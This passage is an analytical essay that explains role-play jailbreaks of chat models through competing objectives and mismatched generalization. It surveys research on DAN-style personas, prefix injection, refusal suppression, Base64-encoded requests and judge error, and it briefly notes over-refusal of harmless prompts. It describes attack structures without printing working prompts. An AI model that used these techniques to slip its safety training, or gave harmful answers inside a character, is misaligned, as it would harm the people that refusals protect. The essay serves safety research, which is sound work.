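# Competing Objectives and Mismatched Generalization as Explanations of Role-Play Jailbreaks

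## How refusals are trained and how role-play gets around them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A role-play jailbreak does this by giving the model a character or a scene. For example, the prompt may tell the model to play a master thief or an AI without rules, then put the harmful request to that character. Users found this technique within days of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It takes no technical skill, and in tests published in 2026 it still removed most refusals from several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

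Researchers disagree about why role-play jailbreaks work. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks in general. The goals of a model's training may conflict (competing objectives), or safety training may fail to cover some kinds of input that the model's other abilities do cover (mismatched generalization). A rival view attributes role-play jailbreaks to the character itself. All of these explanations depend on how a chat model learns to refuse.

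### Where refusals come from

Developers train a chat model in roughly three stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge and varied collection of text. The collection includes novels, film scripts, chemistry textbooks and extremist tracts, so the resulting "base model" can continue a villain's monologue or a laboratory protocol about equally well. Pretraining does not teach it to refuse requests. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question with an answer instead of, for instance, more questions. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, first with supervised examples (harmful requests paired with the replies the developer wants) and then with reinforcement learning.

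The last two stages overlap in practice, because developers often mix safety examples into the instruction data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models from several families at each stage and found near-zero refusal in the base models and reliable refusal after instruction tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed one open model, OLMo 3 7B, through its released checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final instruct model 3.9%. However, the rate rose during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not bring it back down to its level after supervised tuning. Later training can therefore undo part of the effect of the safety examples, even without an attacker.

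Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on answers it writes itself. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty as the model drifts away from the reference model, the version it started from. These later steps need little direct human input. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took only the prompts from a human-preference dataset and used an existing open reward model to produce every score. The reward model's ability to judge answers limits what this kind of training can teach. *Rufus-Air* deemed some prompts unsuitable for this stage, including ones with complicated constraints, because the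 reward model could not score the answers reliably.

Recent safety training differs from the 2023 version in two ways that matter for role-play. First, OpenAI has replaced a reward based on whether the model correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the new method, in which reinforcement learning penalizes unsafe output by its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so a partial, harmless answer can score well. Second, training now includes jailbreak attempts. The safety stage in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mixes them with single questions, long conversations and tool use, and drops tasks that the supervised model already handles reliably.

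This training can also cause over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The instruction tuning that lowered attack success in *How I Aligned Your Model* also raised refusals of harmless prompts. Beam's developers saw the same tradeoff within a single training run. During reinforcement learning, the model got better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and a later stage reversed both changes. Over-refusal can include refusing to write harmless fiction.

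### The parts of a role-play jailbreak

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) split the text around a harmful request into three parts that they could add or remove separately: the persona the model is to adopt, the scenario, and the answer instructions. The answer instructions, which they call the suffix, set the task and the rules for the reply. The request itself usually stays in plain words, unlike in attacks that hide it in a code or a rare language.

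Fortune (2023) reported, for example, that ChatGPT declined a direct question about how to pick a lock and called it illegal. Taipei Times (2023) described a prompt that got around this refusal by first asking the chatbot to play an evil character. A fuller version would use all three parts: an old burglar as the persona, an apprentice's first lesson as the scenario, and an instruction to reply only in the burglar's voice.

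Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four such wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis, and tested them on four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. Averaged over the four wrappers, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%. But for every model except Gemma, the plain requests came with a short system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and the wrapped requests did not, so the missing message may explain some of the drop. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusal rate also fell sharply.

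The best-known role-play jailbreak is "DAN", short for "do anything now". Before it appeared, and within days of ChatGPT's launch, the programmer Simon Willison suggested asking ChatGPT what evil characters might do in a novel. DAN began with a Reddit post in December 2022, in which a 22-year-old student told ChatGPT to pretend to be an AI free of its usual rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that some users found within days that the prompt had stopped working, suspected OpenAI of patching it, and reworded it as DAN 2.0, 3.0 and later versions. DAN 5.0, in February 2023, added a game in which ChatGPT lost tokens whenever it broke character and would "cease to exist" at zero.

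Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The original DAN and its close variants were the earliest large family and the most widespread, but they stopped spreading after October 2023. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT resisted most of the prompts, with about 71% of those tested succeeding less than a tenth of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857, which suggests that whatever defenses OpenAI had added depended heavily on the wording.

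### Villains in harmless fiction

Most role-play prompts are not jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues drew their jailbreaks from 15,140 shared prompts, only about 9% of which platform users had marked as jailbreaks. When they mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter that blocked everything resembling role-play would mostly affect people who wanted a story.

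Whether a role-play reply counts as a jailbreak depends on what it contains. A model that writes a poisoner's gloating speech has only voiced a villain. If the speech includes a usable recipe, the model has complied with a harmful request, because the recipe is just as useful in a character's voice. Shen and colleagues applied a similar standard, counting an attack as failed when the reply explained what a malicious program is without giving the steps to build it.

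Some cases are harder to judge. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples from a set of persona prompts covering 44 categories of harm. In one, an embittered former academic is asked how he advises students frustrated with a corrupt education system. He could answer with a bitter tirade, which would be in character and harmless, or with a method for cheating undetected, which would not be harmless. Another persona is a bigot who is asked for persuasive tactics. A monologue written for him as a scene in a novel could also be used as a pamphlet. Checking the reply for usable instructions does little to settle such cases, because with hate speech and disinformation the text itself is the harm.

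For each harmful request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both into the same wrapper. If a safeguard works, the model should refuse the harmful request and help with the harmless one. They also scored refusal and harmful compliance separately, with a third label for replies that were neither.

### What an attack success rate measures

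Studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests that the attack got the model to answer. An automatic judge nearly always decides what counts as an answer. Early studies used keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Wei and colleagues instead sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not grade the answers for quality or accuracy. More recent judges are language models that follow a scoring guide.

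A reply can avoid refusal phrases and still not help with the request. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six common judges against human labels. One of his two datasets contains 330 replies to jailbreak prompts, from which its creators had already removed the refusals. Humans had labelled only 73 of these replies (22%) as successful jailbreaks. On the same replies, the widely used judge JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. The judges also differ in how they treat fiction. JailbreakRadar, another of the six, can count indirect, incomplete or fictionalized content as a success, which could change role-play results considerably.

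A judge can also distort a comparison while being equally accurate on both sides of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic for one reply per request. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

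Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first model and labels 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 0.60. With 76% and 16% on the second model, the measured rate is 0.46. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. The same thing can happen between two kinds of attack on one model, for example if the judge grades stories less accurately than lists of steps.

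The number of attempts matters as much. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, in which one attack scored 0.89 with the best of 392 replies per request and the other scored 0.31 with a single reply. In their own test, they asked Llama 2 7B each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more random, and the success rate was 0.83. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 under a slightly different judge.

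That list of 160 requests also included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which no usage policy, read sensibly, forbids. Shen and colleagues' questions, which cover legal opinions and political lobbying as well as crime, have a similar weakness. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without any jailbreak, compared with an average of 68.5% with one.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge alone can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the replies in three ways: keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a larger Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT guide, which scores refusals as zero and other replies by how specific and convincing they are. The rates below pool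 the 150 cases for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested science-fiction scene) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge, partly because Vicuna often just translated the request back into English. It did so in 31 of the 50 final replies that Nguyen and colleagues read. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help with the request.

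DeepInception is the role-play attack in the set, and its row is the more troubling one for research on role-play. The spread from 0% to 66% cannot come from picking the best of several replies, because the models gave only one reply per request here. The classifier was far more lenient than the Qwen3 judge on translation and far harsher on the science-fiction scene, so the spread also cannot be explained by one judge being stricter overall. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be sensitive to narrative text, but they had no human labels to test this, and they did not validate the Qwen3 judge in this setting. The 2.7% and 37.3% therefore cannot be taken as the true rates either.

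They also changed how many replies each attack was allowed per request. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, DeepInception scored 32% with one reply, while an attack that keeps rephrasing the request scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and the rephrasing attack scored 16%. The second set-up also gave the rephrasing attack fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

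## Competing objectives as an explanation

Wei and colleagues list three goals that developers trained the leading chat models of 2023 to meet: predicting text, following instructions, and safety. In their competing-objectives account, a jailbreak is a prompt that sets these goals against each other, so that the model must either give the harmful answer or give a reply that the rest of its training has made very unlikely. The model may have been trained extensively to refuse that very request, but it still answers because the other goals outweigh safety.

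Wei and colleagues explained the mechanism with two simple attacks. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a particular sentence. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such a sentence in the text the model learned from, so it continues with an answer. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. Following these rules makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and once the model has begun to answer, it seldom switches to refusing.

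Applied to role-play, the account comes to a short argument:

1. Training has taught the model to follow instructions that look harmless.
2. An instruction to play a character looks harmless.
3. Once the reply is in character, a refusal is an unlikely way for it to continue.
4. Together, the instruction and the text so far pull harder than safety training does, so the model gives the harmful answer.

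In the example of the old burglar and his apprentice, the model adopts the burglar's voice because users who ask for a character usually want the model to play it. Once the burglar has greeted his apprentice, a lesson about locks is more likely to come next than a legal warning.

The claim that character instructions look harmless is true of most role-play, but a role-play jailbreak usually states the harmful request plainly, so the prompt as a whole does not look harmless. The argument works only if the character instruction takes effect before the request triggers a refusal, or separately from it. This is easy to see with a prescribed opening, because the harmless part of the reply comes first, but less clear with a persona, which affects the whole reply.

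There is good evidence that refusals become unlikely once a reply has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens (words or word fragments). Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a stock refusal made it about as safe as a trained one. A prompt that gets the model to start its reply without refusing therefore avoids most of the effect of safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, but its own method has the model assess the request before committing to a reply, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. The weakness therefore comes from current training methods, which developers can change.

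A model can also refuse a request while staying in character. Villains in novels often refuse things, and the burglar could tell his apprentice to go home. A refusal becomes unlikely only if the prompt also says that the character never refuses, or tells the model to begin its reply by agreeing to the request.

### Changing one part of the attack

To test the mechanism, Wei and colleagues changed the key part of each attack but kept its layout. They replaced the prescribed opening with "Hello!" and inverted the rules against refusal phrases, so the prompt invited the model to consider apologizing. They used 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests each model answered.

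| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening that accepts the request | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusal phrases | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| Inverted rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4, 22% is only seven requests and 6% is two. Even if both of the neutral opening's successes were among those seven, a sign test on the other five gives p = 0.06, so the difference between the openings on GPT-4 could be chance. The evidence for the rules is stronger, with eight successes against none (p = 0.008) and the same pattern in all three models. The pattern for the opening also appears in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude v1.3 refused every request under either opening.

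The inverted rules encourage refusal, so they are not a neutral control. Plain requests are a fairer baseline for the size of the effect, and GPT-4 answered one of them. But the inverted rules still control for format. They look much like the original rules, so an odd-looking list of rules can't by itself explain why the original worked.

The test of the opening does not separate accepting a request from playing a character. The opening that Wei and colleagues prescribed starts with a villain's laugh, and the speaker then announces that he no longer cares about the rules. Replacing it with "Hello!" removes both the acceptance and the villain. So even if the drop from 22% to 6% is real, GPT-4 may have been continuing an acceptance, as in the competing-objectives account, or continuing a character. An opening that accepts the request in an ordinary voice would help to separate these explanations.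 Wei and colleagues show one such opening working on GPT-4, but they give no success rate for it.

### DAN and four similar characters

Wei and colleagues read the DAN prompt as a combination of the same two pressures. Its dense instructions on how to play DAN exploit the model's training to follow instructions. It also tells the model to start its output with DAN's name in brackets, as in a script. This exploits pretraining, because the likely text after a character's name is that character's line. Wei and colleagues based this reading on the prompt's structure and did not test DAN with the label or the instructions removed. Chowdhury and colleagues later tested role-play prompts on open models by removing parts in this way.

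The label also does less than the prescribed opening in the experiment above, since a name in brackets does not express agreement to the request. It leads to a harmful answer only because the instructions have already described DAN as someone who would give one.

Wei and colleagues tested four popular prompts that resemble DAN, all from a website where users shared jailbreaks. Each combines a persona with detailed instructions and a label or symbol that marks the reply. On GPT-4, the prompt called AIM got answers to 75% of the requests, two versions of "Developer Mode" got 53% and 50%, and "Evil Confidant" got none. All four have the features that the competing objectives explanation relies on, so it can't explain these differences without some further measure of how strongly each prompt pushes the model to comply.

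Evil Confidant is the most informative of the four. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 66% of the requests and GPT-4 answered none. When Wei and colleagues moved the same instructions into GPT-4's system message, GPT-4 answered 53%, so their position must have mattered. GPT-4 may have given more weight to instructions in the system message, where developers normally put theirs, which would fit competing objectives well. But OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to refuse such characters only when they appear in a user's message, which would be a gap in coverage.

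### The InstructGPT training objective

Wei and colleagues locate the root of the conflict in the quantity that training optimizes, and consider the dataset and the size of the model less likely causes. Their example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, whose objective they describe as the basis for GPT-4's. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the objective that reinforcement learning maximizes. In slightly simplified notation it is

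E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the model's reply, z is a passage of pretraining text, and E stands for an average. π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the reply, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives it, in this case the supervised fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

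The reward, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the reply. The difference between two replies' scores represents the log odds that a human labeler would prefer one to the other. In InstructGPT, this term discouraged refusal because Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They left refusals to later work. When they asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave tips.

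InstructGPT therefore had no separate safety goal to compete with its other goals. If a later developer adds one by teaching the reward model to prefer refusals of harmful requests, the same reward term covers both harmlessness and helpfulness. The main conflict, between answering and refusing, is then within that term, and the other two terms matter less.

The penalty β log(π/π_SFT) keeps the model close to the reference model. It therefore discourages refusal on prompts that the reference model usually answers, and helps preserve refusal where the reference model already refuses.

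The KL penalty is also weak at this setting (β = 0.02). Suppose that all refusals of a given prompt earn one reward, all answers earn a reward lower by Δ, and the pretraining term has no effect. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(Δ/β). If labelers prefer the refusal only 55% of the time, Δ is about 0.2 and the odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model refused 1% of the time, the trained model would refuse 99.6% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the calculation suggests that a penalty of this size would not prevent refusals on a training prompt where they earn even slightly more reward than answers.

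**The pretraining term, γ E[log π(z)],** rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at standard language tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. It helps preserve the model's habit of continuing a text plausibly, which the competing-objectives account relies on once a reply is in character. However, the term applies to ordinary documents, not to replies to users, so it can work against refusal only indirectly, through the parameters that both tasks share. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues warn that it may make undesirable behavior more likely if the pretraining data contain such behavior.

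Their toxicity tests allow a rough comparison of these pressures. They told models to continue sentences in maximally biased and offensive language and scored the toxicity of the results with an automatic classifier. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 0.285, the model trained without the pretraining term 0.427, and the model trained with it 0.400. Training on human preferences thus made the model more toxic on request, even without the pretraining term. At 6 billion parameters, the model trained with the pretraining term scored higher than the one trained without it (0.512 compared with 0.382), so the term's effect is inconsistent. The results support the claim that training models to follow instructions makes them more likely to give harmful answers. They can't show how strong this effect is relative to safety training, because InstructGPT was not trained to refuse.

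### Which model the penalty refers to

Wei and colleagues describe the InstructGPT objective as including a term for "KL divergence from the base model". KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and this kind of training usually uses it to penalize a model for moving away from the base model. They conclude that a tradeoff between safety and pretraining is inherent even during safety training.

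But Ouyang and colleagues measured the divergence from the supervised model. They used the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference only in side experiments, which tested whether a stronger penalty could repair the losses on language tasks. (It could not, even at 100 times the usual strength.)

The difference matters because base models almost never refuse. A penalty for moving away from the base model would discourage nearly every refusal that safety training tried to teach, while a penalty for moving away from a supervised model that already refuses would not. Wei and colleagues may have used "base model" loosely to mean whatever model reinforcement learning starts from, but then the penalty supports their conclusion much less.

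The pretraining term still supports the competing-objectives explanation, at least for InstructGPT, but other training recipes have changed that term. *Safe RLHF* (2023) follows the InstructGPT procedure but computes the "pretraining" loss on supervised instruction data, because the original pretraining data were not available. Neither the penalty nor this loss then uses raw pretraining text. If a role-play jailbreak works on such a model because a refusal would be an implausible continuation, the cause is a tendency left over from pretraining that no term in the later objective maintains.

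The reward and the penalty apply only to prompts in the training set. If the set contains no role-play, the model's behavior on role-play prompts depends on how its training generalizes, so a conflict between the two can't be the whole explanation.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Part of the difficulty is that the four steps of the role-play argument use "objective" in more than one sense. The word can mean at least three things here: a term in the training loss, like the three above; a priority that the model in effect applies when it answers, such as helpfulness over harmlessness; or a goal that the prompt sets, such as staying in character.

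The claim that training has taught the model to follow harmless-looking instructions is about the training loss, and the InstructGPT results support it. The claim that a character instruction looks harmless is about how the model classifies the prompt, not about objectives in any sense. The claim that a refusal is unlikely in character depends on which part of the prompt makes it unlikely. Habits learned in pretraining are enough if the prompt prescribes an opening that accepts the request, but with a persona the model also has to keep to the role it was given.

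The conclusion that the harmful answer wins depends on what the model prioritizes when it answers, which can't be determined from the training loss. InstructGPT's γ is more than a thousand times its β, but the two coefficients multiply different quantities measured on different data, so their ratio doesn't show that the model puts plausible text first. A model trained on conflicting loss terms might still learn to refuse harmful requests whatever voice it is writing in. A conflict in training makes a conflict in the answer possible, but researchers need separate evidence that it occurs.

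Studies of models' internal activations give mixed support for the competing-objectives explanation. If other goals outweigh harmlessness, the model should still represent the request as harmful while it answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some jailbreaks fit this pattern, lowering the internal signal for refusal while the signal for harmfulness stayed high. Some persuasive prompts lowered both signals. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it examined, which fits the explanation less well. It also looked directly for competition between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the results were inconclusive.

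Some later work uses the term for goals within the prompt itself. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) defines competing objectives as conflicting goals that the prompt gives the model: a request it would normally reject, and a secondary goal that leads it to accept. DAN is one of its examples. But these two goals are compatible, as when a user asks for a lesson in lock-picking and for a character who will teach it. The conflict is with the model's training to refuse, which the definition mentions only in passing.

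Fidelity to a role may nevertheless be a separate influence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) identified one direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and another associated with adopting a persona, and changed each during role-play attacks. The attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when refusal was strengthened at a single layer, 79.5% when only the persona was suppressed, and 17.5% with both changes. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that role-play is a problem of persona and not of how strong refusal is. Suppressing the persona barely helped unless refusal was also strengthened, as one would expect if the two were competing.

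### Whether any failure can be called a conflict

One objection to this account is that it can describe any result after the fact. Whether a model trained to be helpful and harmless gives a harmful answer or refuses, one can say that the objective matching the result outweighed the other. This applies even to a harmful request written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Wei and colleagues use such requests as their main example of mismatched generalization, but one could also say that the instruction to decode and answer the request outweighed safety.

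*Speak Out of Turn* (2024), a study of harmful requests in multi-turn conversations, shows how easily both explanations can be applied to the same failures. It attributes them to competing objectives, because the model's training to follow instructions from turn to turn works against harmlessness, and to mismatched generalization, because such conversations are rare in safety training. Both explanations may be correct, but the failures alone can't show that they are.

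The objection is weaker if researchers specify in advance which part of the prompt pulls the model toward complying. They can then remove that part, keep the request, and predict that fewer attacks will succeed. The comparison between the refusal-phrase rules and their inverted version is a test of this kind, and the account's prediction held on three models.

Wei and colleagues also defend their two principles more broadly, on the grounds that they used them to design new attacks that worked. Their strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the 32 requests. This shows that the principles are useful to an attacker, but it is much weaker evidence about role-play, because the combination mixed a prescribed opening and rules against refusal phrases with Base64 and other devices, and didn't use a persona like DAN.

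Role-play would need its own tests. A researcher could keep the burglar and the request but add that the burglar sometimes turns his apprentice down, or keep the character and remove only the rule against breaking character. If competing objectives explain the jailbreak, each change should reduce harmful compliance. Wei and colleagues did not run such tests on any of their role-play prompts.

A defender of the competing-objectives account can say that GPT-4's safety training outweighed the character in the Evil Confidant prompt. That may be right, but the only evidence for their relative strength is the result it is supposed to explain. One way to test the explanation independently would be to measure how reliably each prompt keeps a model in character on harmless requests, and then check whether the most reliable prompts also produce the most harmful answers.

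Evil Confidant's success rate fell from 66% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero on GPT-4, which also weakens the claim that the form of the training objective is the root cause. If OpenAI trained both models with the same kind of objective, something else must explain the difference, such as more safety data or a more capable model. The objective could still create the conflict, with the data determining whether the model complies.

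Wei and colleagues could not check any of this directly because GPT-4 and Claude were closed models. The researchers could send prompts and read replies but not see the weights, the training data or the loss. They describe their results as only indirect confirmation and call for open replications of safety-trained models. With such a model, a researcher could drop the pretraining term or change the reference model, keep the safety data fixed, and test whether role-play prompts become less effective.

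## Mismatched generalization as an explanation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a chat model learns abilities, such as reading an encoding or continuing a play, that its safety training may not cover. In the mismatched-generalization account, a jailbreak is a prompt that relies on such an ability. The model's pretraining and instruction tuning extend to the prompt, but its safety training does not. The prompt therefore triggers no refusal that another objective would have to outweigh, and the model answers, as Wei and colleagues put it, "without safety considerations".

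To support this explanation, researchers have to show that the model has the ability and that its safety training does not extend to that ability. The coverage of safety training is the range of inputs on which it is effective, which can be wider than the training data. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English may also refuse them in French, and developers claimed in 2022 that safety training carries over between languages. So even if the safety data contained no role-play, that alone would not prove that safety training does not cover role-play.

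### Requests in Base64

Wei and colleagues' main example is a harmful request written in Base64, an easily reversed encoding. They suppose that GPT-4 learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but that its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in this form. They tested encoding the request, asking for an encoded reply, and doing both. The table gives the share of their 32 harmful requests that each model answered, and the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that were neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

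| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded request and encoded reply | 34% | 38% | 3% | 91% |
| Encoded request only | 9% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Encoded request with no instructions | 16% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Encoded reply only | 6% | 3% | 0% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64 prompts well enough for the attack to work, and it also failed on a harmless control question. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies when both the request and the reply were in Base64, and it answered 11 of the 32 requests, compared with one in plain text. Half of the requests came from OpenAI's report on testing GPT-4, so OpenAI clearly meant GPT-4 to refuse those.

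The Base64 results give only mixed support for mismatched generalization. GPT-4 still refused 66% of the requests in the full attack and 88% when only the request was encoded, so much of its safety training evidently carried over to Base64. Encoding only the request is the purest test of this explanation, because it changes the input without constraining the reply, but it had no clear effect. GPT-4 answered three requests, compared with one without encoding, which could easily be chance, and Claude answered none.

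The attack also needed the model to reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues infer that what the model has already written in a reply affects whether it goes on to refuse, which is also how a prescribed opening works. If so, their main example of mismatched generalization depends partly on a mechanism they use to explain competing objectives. A gap in safety training could also explain the result, since the model may never have learned to write a refusal in Base64. Either way, encoding the request and encoding the reply reinforced each other. If their effects on GPT-4 had been independent, about 15% of the requests would have been answered, rather than 34%.

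### Whether role-play is a similar case

A role-play jailbreak is written in ordinary language and usually states the harmful request openly. Safety training has probably included a question very similar to the one about locks in the old burglar example. If the training doesn't generalize to the burglar's lesson, the text surrounding the request must be the reason.

Wei and colleagues also use mismatched generalization to explain why some readable prompts work. One asks for an encyclopedia article on the harmful topic. GPT-4 complied with 38% of these requests and Claude v1.3 with none. Another hides the request among unrelated writing tasks, which worked on 44% of requests for GPT-4 and 47% for Claude. But competing objectives can explain the encyclopedia prompt equally well, because encyclopedia articles don't normally open with a refusal to discuss their subject.

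Explaining jailbreaks by gaps in safety training can also be circular. If the only evidence that the training doesn't cover a prompt is that the model answered it, the explanation just restates the result. Base64 largely avoids this problem because anyone can see before running a test that an encoded string looks nothing like a normal request. It is harder to measure how much a scene between a burglar and his apprentice differs from an ordinary question. With an open model and its safety data, a researcher could count the examples that include a fictional character and how many of those also include a harmful request, then use the counts to predict failures before testing the model.

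### Format, character and combination

The claim that safety training doesn't cover role-play could mean that it misses the format, particular characters, or the combination of a familiar character with a harmful request. Developers would need different data to close each gap.

The format gap most resembles the Base64 case. Every safety example might consist of a user asking a question and an assistant answering in its own voice. Pretraining data also includes novels, which set speech inside narration, scripts, which put a name before each line, and forum role-play, in which one writer sets a scene and another replies in character, taking turns. Because forum role-play is laid out much like a chat, a base model has probably seen many good examples of how to answer a message that opens a scene.

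The role-play format alone doesn't explain GPT-4's results. AIM worked on most requests, but Evil Confidant, which has much the same format, worked on none. If the format were the whole problem, the choice of character would hardly matter, and a librarian character would give harmful answers about as often as a burglar. More recent models are also unlikely to have a gap in their training for this format, because developers now include jailbreak attempts in safety training. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play by early 2023.

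A gap in the characters that safety training covers could explain the difference between AIM and Evil Confidant. Developers may train a model to refuse when asked to play DAN or similar characters but leave out most of the many others it learned in pretraining. Novels describe the motives and working habits of poisoners and smugglers, and scripts show how they speak. In forum role-play, writers often list an invented character's traits before the story starts, much as a jailbreak prompt does. Evil Confidant is a generic villain whom the prompt frees from all rules. AIM is more elaborate, an amoral chatbot in a story by a fictional Machiavelli, and GPT-4's safety training may have included fewer characters like it.

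This is a guess about data that OpenAI has not published, and AIM was already popular. It ranked second by user votes on a jailbreak-sharing site on April 13, 2023, about two weeks before Wei and colleagues began testing GPT-4. The gap could also involve particular wordings rather than a whole character, since Shen and colleagues made known jailbreak prompts succeed more often by slightly changing their wording.

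A combination gap occurs when safety training covers the parts of a prompt separately but rarely or never together. The model learns to refuse plain harmful requests and to join in with harmless role-play, but its training data contain few or no harmful requests that ask it to play a villain. It therefore gets little or no training in which behavior to follow when both apply.

Pretraining data contains fewer examples of characters giving usable harmful instructions than one might expect. Novels and scripts have many villains but few such instructions, because a scene about a poisoning doesn't need to state the dose. The same is probably true of most forum role-play. Technical details like the dose appear in textbooks and manuals, which don't have villains. To give a harmful answer in character, the model therefore mostly combines material from separate sources, and it can do this for almost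 any character and subject. To cover role-play, refusal would have to extend to new combinations as easily as the model's other abilities do.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a related failure in one open model, whose safeguards mostly held against single attack techniques but failed against combinations of them.

The combination gap fits nearly every role-play jailbreak, which makes it hard to test as an explanation. In such a jailbreak, by definition, the model refuses the plain request but answers it in the role-play, and most chat models also play characters harmlessly. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to show that the training data lacks examples of harmful requests within role-play, or add such examples for some characters and see how the model responds when playing others. The combination gap is also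 close to competing objectives. Refusing and staying in character do conflict, partly because the training data doesn't establish which should take priority.

### How the two attacks change with scale

Wei and colleagues argue that mismatched generalization can get worse as models grow, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They cite Base64 as evidence. They expected the same pattern with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of the requests in ROT13, but they suggested that its successor might read the cipher reliably.

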